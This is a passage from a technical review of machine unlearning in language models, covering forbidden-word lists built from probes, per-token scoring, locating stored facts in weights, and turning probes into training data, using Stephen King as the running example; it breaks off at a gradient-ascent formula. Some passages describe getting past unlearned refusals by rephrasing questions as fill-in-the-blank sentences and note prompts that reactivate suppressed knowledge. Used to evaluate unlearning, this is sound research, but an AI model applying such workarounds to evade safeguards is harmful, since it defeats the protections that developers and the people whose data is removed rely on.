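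Plain, predictable prose can also score high without having been in the training data. Kim and colleagues note that tests of this kind do little better than chance on a language model's main training data. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *GUARD* that a difference in scores between two sets of texts can also reflect differences in date or subject. Min-k% is therefore more useful for ranking candidate texts than for deciding whether a model knows a particular fact.

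### Repeating the check for each model

RWKU's filter shows only what Llama 3 8B could answer. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, scored 0.474 on the plain questions before any unlearning when Jin and colleagues tested it, and 0.523 when Zaradoukas and colleagues tested it for PURGE, the method that trains a model to avoid forbidden words. Since most of the expected answers are a few words long, these scores mean that Phi-3 missed roughly half the questions. An engineer who reused all 2,879 questions would treat perhaps 1,400 facts as known that Phi-3 could not state.

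Skipping the check also makes unlearning results hard to interpret. A score of 0.40 after training would be a large drop for Llama 3 but a small one for Phi-3.

The text that models have memorised varies just as much from one model to another. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost entirely, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the latter from its opening words alone. A list of forbidden sentences for that model would be far too long for most of the others.

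### Refusals and invented answers

A refusal adds no words to the list, even though the model may still have the knowledge. Zaradoukas and colleagues give an example with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model is told to forget King, and a user then asks who wrote *The Shining*. In its final answer, the model states that it has no information about the author, but its intermediate steps name King.

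Changing the form of a question can get past a refusal. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse questions about a person, its score on plain questions fell from 76.4% to 13.4%, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9% to 72.7%. If a model refuses a question, an engineer can therefore test the same fact with a fill-in-the-blank sentence. With access to token probabilities, the engineer can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Stephen King" and several other authors' names as answers. If neither test is conclusive, it is safest to record the fact as unresolved.

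Invented answers cause the opposite problem by adding words to the list that correspond to no knowledge in the model. Comparing answers with a reference would catch them, but an engineer who has only a name often has no reference. Kim and colleagues check consistency instead in CONFS, their method for building a forget set from the target model's own statements. They ask the model the same question several times with some randomness. A separate classifier then estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the recorded one, and they keep the recorded answer if the average probability is below 0.7.

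This rule is lenient. If three answers out of five flatly contradict the recorded one and the other two agree with it, the average is about 0.6 and the record stays. The rule also keeps errors that the model repeats consistently. Kim and colleagues do this on purpose, because a user will see a stable false statement about a person as readily as a true one. This is reasonable for privacy, but it means the list describes what the model tends to write, not what it learned from documents.

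In TOFU, the experimenters know exactly what the model learned, so Kim and colleagues could measure how much of each forget set the model had invented. Facts outside the model's training made up 91% of a forget set from simple free recall, 68% of one made in the style of RWKU, and 54% of the one from CONFS. With the consistency check, the model gave correct answers about retained facts a higher probability under three training methods, but a lower one under the fourth (0.781, against 0.892 without it).

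*Do LLMs Really Forget?* attaches a confidence score to each fact it extracts from the target model. It treats these facts as the model's knowledge, though it acknowledges that some may be incomplete or imprecise. The scores help identify guesses, but a false answer can also receive a high score.

### From answers to entities in PURGE

PURGE starts with the questions that the target model generated for RWKU's refusal training. Zaradoukas and colleagues keep the questions and drop the stock refusals. They say they want a set with high coverage, but they do not measure its coverage. It may be low, since half of the sample questions about King that Jin and colleagues published have the same answer, a town in Maine.

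Zaradoukas and colleagues next ask the target model every question and record its answers. They do not compare the answers with a reference or repeat the questions to check whether the answers are stable, so guesses move to the next step along with knowledge.

GPT-4 then receives the target's name, the recorded answers and instructions to list at most 100 people, places, works, organisations, events and other specific concepts that uniquely characterise the target. The instructions are to avoid generic terms such as "book" and "author" and to leave out any explanation. According to the description of the method, GPT-4 also receives the questions, but the published prompt has no place for them. Without the questions, short answers can be hard to interpret. For example, "Maine" means little without the question of where King was born.

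Finally, Zaradoukas and colleagues check the entries by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive. They give no rule for ranking them, so another team might keep a different 50. A fixed number also fits some people poorly. King has published more than sixty novels, so the titles alone would overfill his list, while the model might not contain 50 identifying facts about a little-known person.

Giving GPT-4 the target model's answers is meant to fit the list to that model, which is the main advantage over asking GPT-4 for a list of King's works. But GPT-4 contains a great deal of information about King, and the prompt doesn't forbid adding names that appear in none of the answers. An easy safeguard would be to search the recorded answers for each entry and drop any that doesn't appear.

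The following entries illustrate what such a list could contain. They are made up for this purpose and do not come from PURGE's data.

| Possible entry | Connection with King | Problem it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| *Carrie* | First published novel | Also a common first name |
| *It* | Novel about a murderous clown | One of the commonest words in English |
| *The Shining* | Novel | Also the title of Kubrick's film |
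| Pennywise | The clown in *It* | Very few |
| Richard Bachman | Pen name | "Bachman" alone may not match |
| Castle Rock | Fictional town in Maine | Also a real town in Colorado and a film company |
| Maine | Birthplace and frequent setting | Appears in answers about the state |
| Tabitha King | Wife, also a novelist | A separate person, whom nobody asked to remove |
| Jack Torrance | Main character of *The Shining* | Appears in questions about the film |

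The last entry conflicts with RWKU's boundary, under which the model should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. A full-sentence answer would naturally contain both "Jack Torrance" and "The Shining", so a correct reply naming Jack Nicholson would count as a failure to forget King.

### Does the choice of extraction model matter?

Zaradoukas and colleagues repeated the procedure for King with five other models in place of GPT-4. They then trained Phi-3 on each list and ran the usual tests. Lower scores on questions about King mean more forgetting, and higher scores on neighbouring knowledge mean less damage.

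| Model that extracted the entities | King: blanks | King: questions | King: adversarial | Neighbouring: blanks | Neighbouring: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.464 | 0.250 | 0.497 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.268 | 0.200 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5 | 0.339 | 0.288 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.464 | 0.338 | 0.489 | 0.667 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.339 | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.646 |

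They conclude that performance is stable and that PURGE does not depend on a particular extraction model. The practical part of this conclusion is sound, because every extraction model produced a usable list. Two of them have open weights, so an engineer could run them privately and avoid sending the target's name and the model's answers to another company.

The scores are not very stable across extraction models. On plain questions they range from 0.200 to 0.338, and this difference of 0.138 between two extraction models is larger than the average benefit of PURGE. Over all the people in the main experiment, PURGE lowered Phi-3's average score on such questions by 0.101, from 0.523 to 0.422. The spread also exceeds the average benefit on fill-in-the-blank questions and adversarial probes.

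Some of this spread may be noise. RWKU has only about 14 plain questions per person, so 0.138 is about two questions. The experiment covers one target and reports no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary with the same list, so it can't establish whether the choice of extraction model matters.

DeepSeek R1's list produced the lowest scores on all three kinds of question about King and on both kinds of neighbouring question, possibly because it contained more words that King shares with related subjects. Comparing the lists entry by entry would test this. DeepSeek's row also stands out on two general tests. It has 0.415 for factual knowledge, where the others score about 0.15, and 0.180 for truthfulness, where the others score at least 0.34. These two numbers may have been swapped in the table.

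### Taking the words from known text

An earlier method worked from the source text. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 go through the novels and list names and expressions peculiar to them ("anchor terms"), with a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, thirty times as many as a PURGE list.

A fantasy series full of invented words is an easy case for this approach because few sentences about anything else contain "Hogwarts". King's novels are harder because they mostly use ordinary names and places. A list taken from the books can include terms the model never learned, while a list taken from the model's answers omits any terms the probes didn't bring out.

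GUARD, built by Deng and colleagues, makes a new list for every question without changing the model's weights. A classifier first checks whether a prompt concerns the target. If it does, the system finds the most similar answer in the forget data, and GPT-4o-mini picks out the phrases that must not appear. While the model writes, the system discards continuations that match one of those phrases or whose latest word is close to one in meaning. The method needs the answers to be forgotten in advance, but a checked file of probes and answers could supply them.

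Deng and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the phrases, using Llama 2 7B and two of TOFU's invented authors. The table gives the overlap between the model's replies and the answers it was supposed to forget, again measured with ROUGE-L.

| Words that GUARD blocks | Overlap with the original answers |
|---|---|
| Phrases chosen by GPT-4o-mini | 0.391 |
| Phrases chosen by Llama 2 7B | 0.405 |
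| Words the model predicts with high confidence | 0.216 |
| First half of the words in each answer | 0.072 |
| Every word in each answer | 0.018 |
| *For comparison: a model never trained on these authors* | 0.408 |

A model that never learned about an author still writes "The author was born in", so its answer shares many words with the correct one. Blocking every word pushes the overlap below that level. Blocking the phrases chosen by either language model comes much closer to how a model that never learned about the author behaves. Llama 2 did as well as GPT-4o-mini, which is also good for privacy, at least where each answer is short and contains an obvious fact.

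Deng and colleagues also used a statistical test to measure similarity to the model that was never trained on the authors. The test gave the same value, 0.165, whether they blocked selected phrases, half the words or all of them. With about 40 questions in the test, an engineer who relied on that value alone could easily miss a bad list.

### Scoring each token

A fixed list treats a word the same everywhere. Other methods label or score each token in context, so "It" can count as forbidden in "King wrote *It*" but not in "It was raining". These methods start with a forget set, which could be the target model's own answers.

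Targeted Information Forgetting, from *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, divides each answer into unwanted and general words. One way to do this is to ask GPT-4. For an answer stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait, GPT-4 marks the city and country as unwanted and the rest, including the man's name, as general.

The other way uses DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. This method hides each word of the answer in turn and has DistilBERT guess it from the question and the remaining words. It labels the words DistilBERT guesses correctly as general and the rest as unwanted. In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, DistilBERT guesses "was" correctly but proposes "Idi" for "Basil", so the method marks the name as unwanted, whereas GPT-4 does not. Leaving the name unmarked fits a request to forget one fact about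 a person, while marking it fits a request to forget the person. But the DistilBERT method marks the name only because it is hard to guess, and would mark an unusual adjective for the same reason.

Selective Unlearning, from *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025), compares the predictions of two helper models, one trained on all the data and one trained only on the data to retain. It selects tokens where the predictions differ by more than a threshold, because these tokens probably carry information specific to the forget set. It then trains against the five-token sequences around each selected token to remove the whole phrase. But building the helper models requires separating the forget data from the retain data, which is hard for an engineer who has only a name.

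Simpler signals need no helper models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses a grammatical parser to pick out nouns and named entities. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses only the target model. It hides tokens to see how the predictions change, and combines this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

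In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) learn the scores during unlearning. They treat a token as specific to the forget set if the model can stop producing it without getting worse on the retain set. Suppressing "Kuwait" after a question about one man's birthplace should do little harm elsewhere, but suppressing "was" would damage nearly every sentence. A small function scores each token from the target model's internal representation of it. Training alternates between adjusting this function and adjusting the model.

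They compared eight ways of scoring tokens on TOFU by measuring how often a token that carries the fact receives a higher score than one that does not. Guessing would give 50%. The learned scores reached 75%, while nouns, entropy and a published importance score reached 67 to 68%. Methods that rely on helper models or word probabilities reached 54 to 63%, and one score that mainly reflects the model's confidence reached only 33%. Confidence is a poor guide because it is often highest for words like "the".

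The correct labels in this comparison come from Zhou and colleagues, who used a language model to produce them. The test therefore measures agreement with that model's labels, which are probably good for short factual sentences but could be less so for a description of a novel. Simply picking out nouns does nearly as well as more elaborate scores, and may be enough to start a list of forbidden words about a person.

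Better labels do not guarantee better unlearning, because the result also depends on the loss. Yüce and colleagues scored each method on forgetting minus damage to retained knowledge. Correct labels with ordinary gradient ascent scored 39.5. The same labels scored 86.2 with a loss that stops lowering a token's probability once it is low enough. That loss scored 41.5 without labels, so the gain came from combining the two.

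An overall forgetting score can also hide changes in the important words. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) measured the probability of informative tokens in TOFU answers, which was about 0.95 before unlearning. Two selective methods left it close to 0.95, while gradient ascent often pushed it lower than in a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. The paper's own method, which weights tokens by entropy, came within 5% of the retrained model. An engineer with a forbidden list can do part of this check by recording the probability of each entry before and after training.

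### What a list misses and what it catches by mistake

The most obvious omission is the target's own name. PURGE's prompt asks for things that characterise King, so GPT-4 might reasonably leave out "Stephen King". In one published example, Phi-3 was asked what pen name the mastermind behind *The Stand* used. It answered "Richard Bachman" before unlearning and "Stephen King" afterwards, naming the person it was supposed to forget. Either the name was missing from the list or the training failed to suppress it.

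Nicknames, initials and translations need their own entries in the list. An exact match can also miss small changes in spelling. Zaradoukas and colleagues also targeted the singer Marie Osmond, whose first single was "Paper Roses". After unlearning, the model called it "Paper Rosie". A program looking for the exact title would not flag this answer, although a reader could guess the song.

Comparing meanings instead of spellings catches some of these cases. When Deng and colleagues removed this comparison from GUARD, the overlap with the original answers rose from 0.391 to 0.497. But GUARD compares only the latest word with the forbidden phrases, so it might catch "frightening" as a substitute for "scary" and would probably miss a description of King that uses only ordinary words. PURGE has the same limitation, and Zaradoukas and colleagues suggest comparing whole answers by meaning in future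 work.

Training can even encourage such substitutes. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that lowering the probability of one token may shift that probability to a close synonym. Their method evens out the probabilities of the leading candidates so that no single replacement becomes much more likely than the others.

People write forbidden lists in words, but models produce tokens. A tokeniser might split "Bachman" into "Bach" and "man", and a rule against the first token would also block the composer's name. To save effort, Zhai and colleagues train only against the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, reasoning that the rest usually follows from them. This works less well if the phrase begins with "The", or if a user types the first half of a name and the model only has to finish it. GUARD's settings are stricter because they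 discard a continuation as soon as it matches any part of a forbidden phrase, which, taken literally, means that an entry for *The Shining* would block the word "The".

Common words are the easiest mistake to find before training. The engineer can search the original model's answers to unrelated questions for each entry on the list and count the matches. "It" would appear in most of the answers and "Pennywise" in almost none. The same test on neighbouring questions would flag "Jack Torrance" and "Maine", and the engineer could delete those entries or make them more specific, for instance by replacing "Maine" with "born in Portland, Maine".

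## Can probes show where in the network the content is stored?

An engineer with access to the model's weights can also use the probes to help find the part of the network that produces the words on the forbidden list. The engineer runs each prompt about King and a control prompt that differs only in its subject, such as "Stephen King was born in the city of" and "Anne Rice was born in the city of", and compares the numbers the network computes for each. The places where the numbers differ are candidates. To test one, the engineer alters it and checks whether the answers about King change while the answers about Rice stay the same.

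If such a map showed which weights store the facts about King, training could change only those weights, which might spare related knowledge. Inspecting the same weights afterwards might help to show whether the facts had been removed or only suppressed.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two terms:

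$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $l$. The attention term $a^{(l)}$ brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^{(l)}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes one token at a time, and it is a weighted sum:

$$m = \sum_i c_i v_i$$

Each $i$ is a neuron, which adds its value vector $v_i$, a fixed part of the weights, to the hidden state, scaled by an activation $c_i$ that depends on the text. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 such neurons, or 352,256 in all. A model can also represent something as a combination of many numbers, which researchers describe as a direction in activation space.

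A difference in activations is weak evidence by itself that a site stores the content. A neuron may respond to "King" because the word also means a monarch, and its activation would then differ between the two birthplace prompts even if it stored nothing about the novelist. The engineer therefore has to alter the site as well.

### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known test of this kind, causal tracing. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". They run it in three ways:

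1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers save the hidden state of every token at every layer and note $P$, the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The model has lost most of the information about the subject, and the probability falls to $P_*$.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved clean copy. The later layers then run as usual and give a probability $P_{*,h}$. The researchers repeat this for each token and layer.

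Two differences summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_* \qquad\qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean probability of 0.923 and a corrupted probability of 0.001 for a nearly identical prompt. If restoring a single hidden state raised the probability to 0.4, that state would account for 0.399 of the total effect of 0.922, or about 43%.

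Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), recovered 8.7 points. The MLP contributed up to 6.6 points at that token and attention only 1.6. States just before the answer also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the word. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

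The corrupted run is a well-matched control, since only the subject differs. But the method needs a prompt that ends where the answer begins, so many of RWKU's fill-in-the-blank sentences would need rewriting into forms like "Stephen King's debut novel is titled". It also traces only one fact at a time. And it shows where information passes during a calculation, which may not be where training should change the network.

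### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used their result to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by changing one MLP matrix, for example to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing helps with this choice. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it separately at several layers, and compared the tracing and editing results layer by layer.

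The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. One goal was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

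Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit at one layer can override what another adds. The experiments used short factual prompts and two fairly small models, and the result might differ for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plot of a novel.

### Finding where the model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but think a different kind of localisation can work. They divide recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers first add information about the athlete's sport to the hidden state. Later components extract this information and turn it into an answer. A method that measures only the effect on the output tends to pick the later components, and editing those may leave the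 fact intact, so that a different kind of question could still elicit it.

Researchers looked for the lookup layers for 1,567 athletes in three sports by training simple classifiers to read the correct sport from the activations at each layer. They chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. This method does not work for general facts, which have too many possible answers. For those, they used path patching, which corrupts the signal between two components and measures the effect on the answer. They first identified the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that feed into those components.

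Guo and colleagues then trained Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected components. Models edited in the lookup layers also chose the new answer in a multiple-choice test, with accuracy more than 40% above that of models edited using any other localisation. Retraining them on half of the original facts brought back about 20% of the other half, compared with up to 63% for models edited using causal tracing. After the causal tracing edits, classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

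The advantage depended on the task. When the researchers edited a model to associate every athlete in a sport with golf, most localisations performed about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one of the four editing tasks, since in the others the facts came back too easily or hardly at all. The search also required manual analysis and many facts of the same form, such as the sports of a thousand athletes. Few of the facts a model stores about King have an equivalent for a thousand other people.

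### Concept vectors

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) start with the model's weights and use questions to check what they find. They multiply a value vector by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The scores indicate which words the vector makes more likely. For a vector about Harry Potter, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "magic". GPT-4 rated how clearly each vector's top 200 tokens expressed a single concept, and the researchers chose the best examples by hand and called them concept vectors.

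The causal test adds random noise to one concept vector and leaves all other weights alone. The model then answers ten questions about the concept and questions about five other concepts. Hong and colleagues kept a vector only if the answers about its concept changed substantially and the other answers did not. This left 105 of 130 candidates in Llama 2 7B and 180 of 245 in OLMo 7B. The test rejected about a fifth of the candidates in Llama and a quarter in OLMo, although their word lists had all looked convincing.

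The unrelated questions are a useful control, but the noise is very large. Its standard deviation is 0.1 in each of Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, so it moves the vector by about $0.1\sqrt{4096} = 6.4$. The model multiplies a value vector by its neuron's activation, so noise this large would spoil the answers to any questions that strongly activate the neuron, whatever the vector contained. The test therefore shows that the neuron matters for the concept, but the evidence that its vector holds related content comes mainly from the list of tokens. Setting the vector to zero would be a gentler test.

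Hong and colleagues then applied standard unlearning methods. With gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus a retain loss, Llama 2's concept vectors moved by only 0.005 on average, and their top tokens stayed almost the same (an overlap of 0.988 out of 1). The model's answers changed much more, with their overlap with the original answers falling to 0.372 for the target concept and to 0.449 even for unrelated ones. The training apparently changed whether the model used these vectors but left their contents in place. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning made the concept vectors more active again.

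A concept vector usually holds only part of what a model knows about a subject. If the vector is intact after unlearning, that is good evidence that the knowledge was not removed, but if it has changed, other weights may still hold the knowledge. Hong and colleagues also deliberately chose concepts with clear vectors, so a person such as King may not have one.

### Tests with planted facts

None of these studies could check its map against the true locations, because nobody knows which weights hold a fact that a model learned in ordinary training. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that treating one localisation method's output as the truth would be circular, since a second method would then score well by agreeing with the first. Several teams have therefore planted facts in weights they chose.

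Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, began with a simpler comparison. They used NPO, a method that treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected responses, to unlearn a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. They let it change only 10% of the value vectors, which they selected with each of three localisation methods and, as a control, at random. The scores below summarise forgetting and retention throughout training, and higher is better.

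| How the 10% was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| By activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| By gradients (MemFlex) | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| By estimated influence of the weights (WAGLE) | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best on both models. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to work on value vectors, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. The methods might also have failed because they found the wrong place, so the researchers next controlled where the content was stored. They first taught each model the retained authors, then taught it the remaining authors by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. Finally, they made the model unlearn the remaining authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

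Knowing where the content was stored made no clear difference to unlearning. With NPO on Llama, the average score was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the others. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the sixteen differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed one large enough to justify a difficult search.

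LACUNA reports more favourable results. Boglioni and colleagues trained OLMo models with one and seven billion weights on the personal details of invented people, and confined each group's details to its own scattered 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured how well the changes from unlearning identified the weights that held the forgotten details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed the answers well but scored 0.515. Gradient difference restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, and fewer addresses resurfaced when the researchers retrained the model on other people's details.

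The benefit did not extend to phone numbers and driver's licences, where SimNPO resisted resurfacing as well as the method that was given the correct weights to target. That method also used a different loss from its rivals, so location may not explain its whole advantage. Lee and colleagues kept the loss fixed and found no benefit, but they did not retrain their models afterwards to see what would return. The two results are compatible if location matters little for suppressing answers and more for keeping them suppressed. However, both teams planted their facts artificially, and ordinary training can spread a fact over many more weights.

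Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also separated finding a fact from choosing where to train. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5 7B, either in its ordinary weights or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Their locator identified where facts were stored almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale as LACUNA's. But the storage place was the better place to unlearn for only 17 of 36 facts. The adapter was better for 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored. The experiment's paired design suggests that half of the facts were in each place. If so, the storage place would be the better one for about 18 facts just because the adapter was nearly always better. The result resembles that of Hase and colleagues in that some places are easier to edit than others.

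Qian and colleagues therefore choose weights by predicting what training would do to them. For each small group of weights $g$, they use gradients to estimate the effect of the planned update on four kinds of text and combine the estimates:

$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

The score rises with the predicted forgetting ($e_F$) and falls with the predicted damage to retained text ($e_R$) or to other behaviour that needs protection ($e_P$). Dividing by the effect on neutral text ($e_N$) penalises groups with broad effects, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A probe set could supply the text for $e_F$, but the other three terms need controls.

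On a dataset based on TOFU, this score, together with a later check on whether to revise the selection, beat or nearly matched ten other ways of choosing weights. One of the ten was random choice, which came within 0.007 of this method and beat seven of the other nine. The comparison combines results from different test sets, so small margins mean little, but it is a second case in which most localisation methods did worse than random choice.

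The choice of model may matter more for unlearning than knowing where the content is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the model and kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. Models that represented the forget and retain knowledge more separately gave a better balance of forgetting and retention under all three algorithms.

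### Activation signatures

Other recent methods use prompts about the target to find a direction instead of a set of weights. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, take facts about a person from Wikipedia and Wikidata and write five kinds of prompt. Some ask for a fact directly, some ask about it in a wider context, some ask for confirmation, some require an explanation, and some contain a false statement. The researchers average the MLP activations over these prompts and subtract an average over negative examples. The difference is the activation signature $d$. A small module then reduces the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

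$$h' = h + \alpha \langle h, d \rangle d$$

Here $d$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ starts at −1, which removes that part completely. Further training transfers the effect to an adapter.

The weak point is the negative examples, which are random noise rather than prompts about other people. Suppose, for example, that each hidden state has two numbers. Prompts about King average (5, 2), the same prompts about Anne Rice average (5, 0), and noise averages (0, 0), so the first number represents novelists in general. If the negative examples are noise, King's signature points along (5, 2), and removing it changes Rice's state from (5, 0) to about (0.7, −1.7). If they are the prompts about Rice, the signature points along (0, 2), and removing it changes King's state to (5, 0) without changing Rice's.

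Mahmood and colleagues limit the damage by triggering the module only when the signature is unusually strong and by penalising changes on harmless prompts. In nine models, the ability to predict unrelated text changed by less than 1.5%. That measure would probably not reveal damage to a model's knowledge of a closely related subject.

They classify the result as "true erasure" in four of the nine models, because the target's name appears in at most 5% of answers and the model gives it little probability early in an answer. Both criteria measure how likely the model is to output the name, so meeting them is evidence of suppression, as this report uses the term.

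### Features and selective directions

A sparse autoencoder divides the activations more finely. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and some correspond to recognisable subjects. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, which first identifies the features that encode a concept such as Harry Potter. It then breaks every MLP value vector into features, edits the vectors in which the chosen features are strong, and puts the edited vectors back into the model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), automatically written descriptions of the features guide the first step. An engineer could also use probes to shortlist features that are active for King and inactive for Rice, but would miss a feature for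 King's screenplays if no probe mentioned them.

The evidence for an advantage over less targeted methods is mixed. In a comparison on eight concepts, including baseball and ancient Rome, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that after PISCES, Gemma 2 2B still answered 6.5% of open-ended questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 5.3%. After RMU, which does not search for features, they answered 8.2% and 4.8%.

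Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, argue that the most prominent directions in a forget set are often the wrong ones to change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 directions along which text about biological hazards varied most accounted for 36.4% of the variation in harmless text from the same field. When translated into words, these directions corresponded to "virus", "outbreaks" and "the", while weaker ones corresponded to specialised laboratory terms. Fine-tuning on similar text, which can bring back forgotten content, also concentrated its changes in the prominent directions.

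RepSelect therefore weakens those directions in each update before applying it. For an activation $a$, the rule is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle v_i$$

The $v_i$ are the $k$ strongest directions in the forget set's gradients, where $k$ is normally 512, and $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of each. RepSelect shrinks a direction to a tenth of its size if it is ten times as strong as the weakest of the $k$, and leaves everything outside the $k$ unchanged. It applies the same rule to the other half of the gradient calculation.

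Sondej and colleagues tested this on three models and five datasets, including RWKU, and stopped every method at the same level of general damage. After fine-tuning on similar text, the probability of the forgotten answers stayed 4 to 40 times further below its original level than with the best rival method. The explanation for this is less certain. In one of their figures, the prominent directions vary about four times as much in the forget set as in the retain set, and the weak ones only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. Taken literally, this means the prominent directions are more specific to the target.

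A version that uses the retain set to compute which directions to weaken did better in follow-up tests. In this version, the controls determine what the method protects. A retain set about other novelists would help protect what King shares with them, but one about cookery would protect little beyond ordinary English.

### What a probe set can support

Questions about King are enough to show what the model can output about him. To claim that certain weights store those answers, an engineer also needs to ask the same questions about comparable people and show that changing the weights affects the answers about King but not the others. The test should use questions that were not used in the search, and should include an equally large change to randomly chosen weights. Given Lee and colleagues' results, that random change is also the first thing to try before restricting training to the weights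 on the map.

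## How are probes turned into training data for suppression?

By this stage the engineer has a forbidden list, a file of questions about King and the target model's checked answers to them. Some unlearning methods train on the recorded answers and others replace them with different ones, while PURGE needs only the questions and the list. Depending on the method, the model may later respond to questions about King with a wrong answer, a refusal or a random guess.

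### Four training examples from one probe

One of RWKU's questions is "What is the title of Stephen King's first published novel?", and Phi-3 answers "Carrie". Four common methods would turn this probe into the following training examples, in which "The Glass Orchard" is a made-up title.

| Method | Training example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The question with "Carrie" | "Carrie" becomes less probable |
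| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | The question with "Carrie" as a rejected answer | The same, but the push fades as the probability falls |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | The question with "The Glass Orchard" as the preferred answer and "Carrie" as the rejected one | The invented title gains on "Carrie" |
| Refusal training | The question with "I do not know the answer" | The refusal becomes more probable |

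Jin and colleagues used questions only for refusal training. For the other three methods, they used the biographies the target model had written. The same formulas work for short answers, although length affects how some of them behave.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the question and $y$ is an answer. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer during training, and $P_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it.

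### Pushing an answer down

Gradient ascent minimises the logarithm of the answer's probability:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log P(y \mid x)$$

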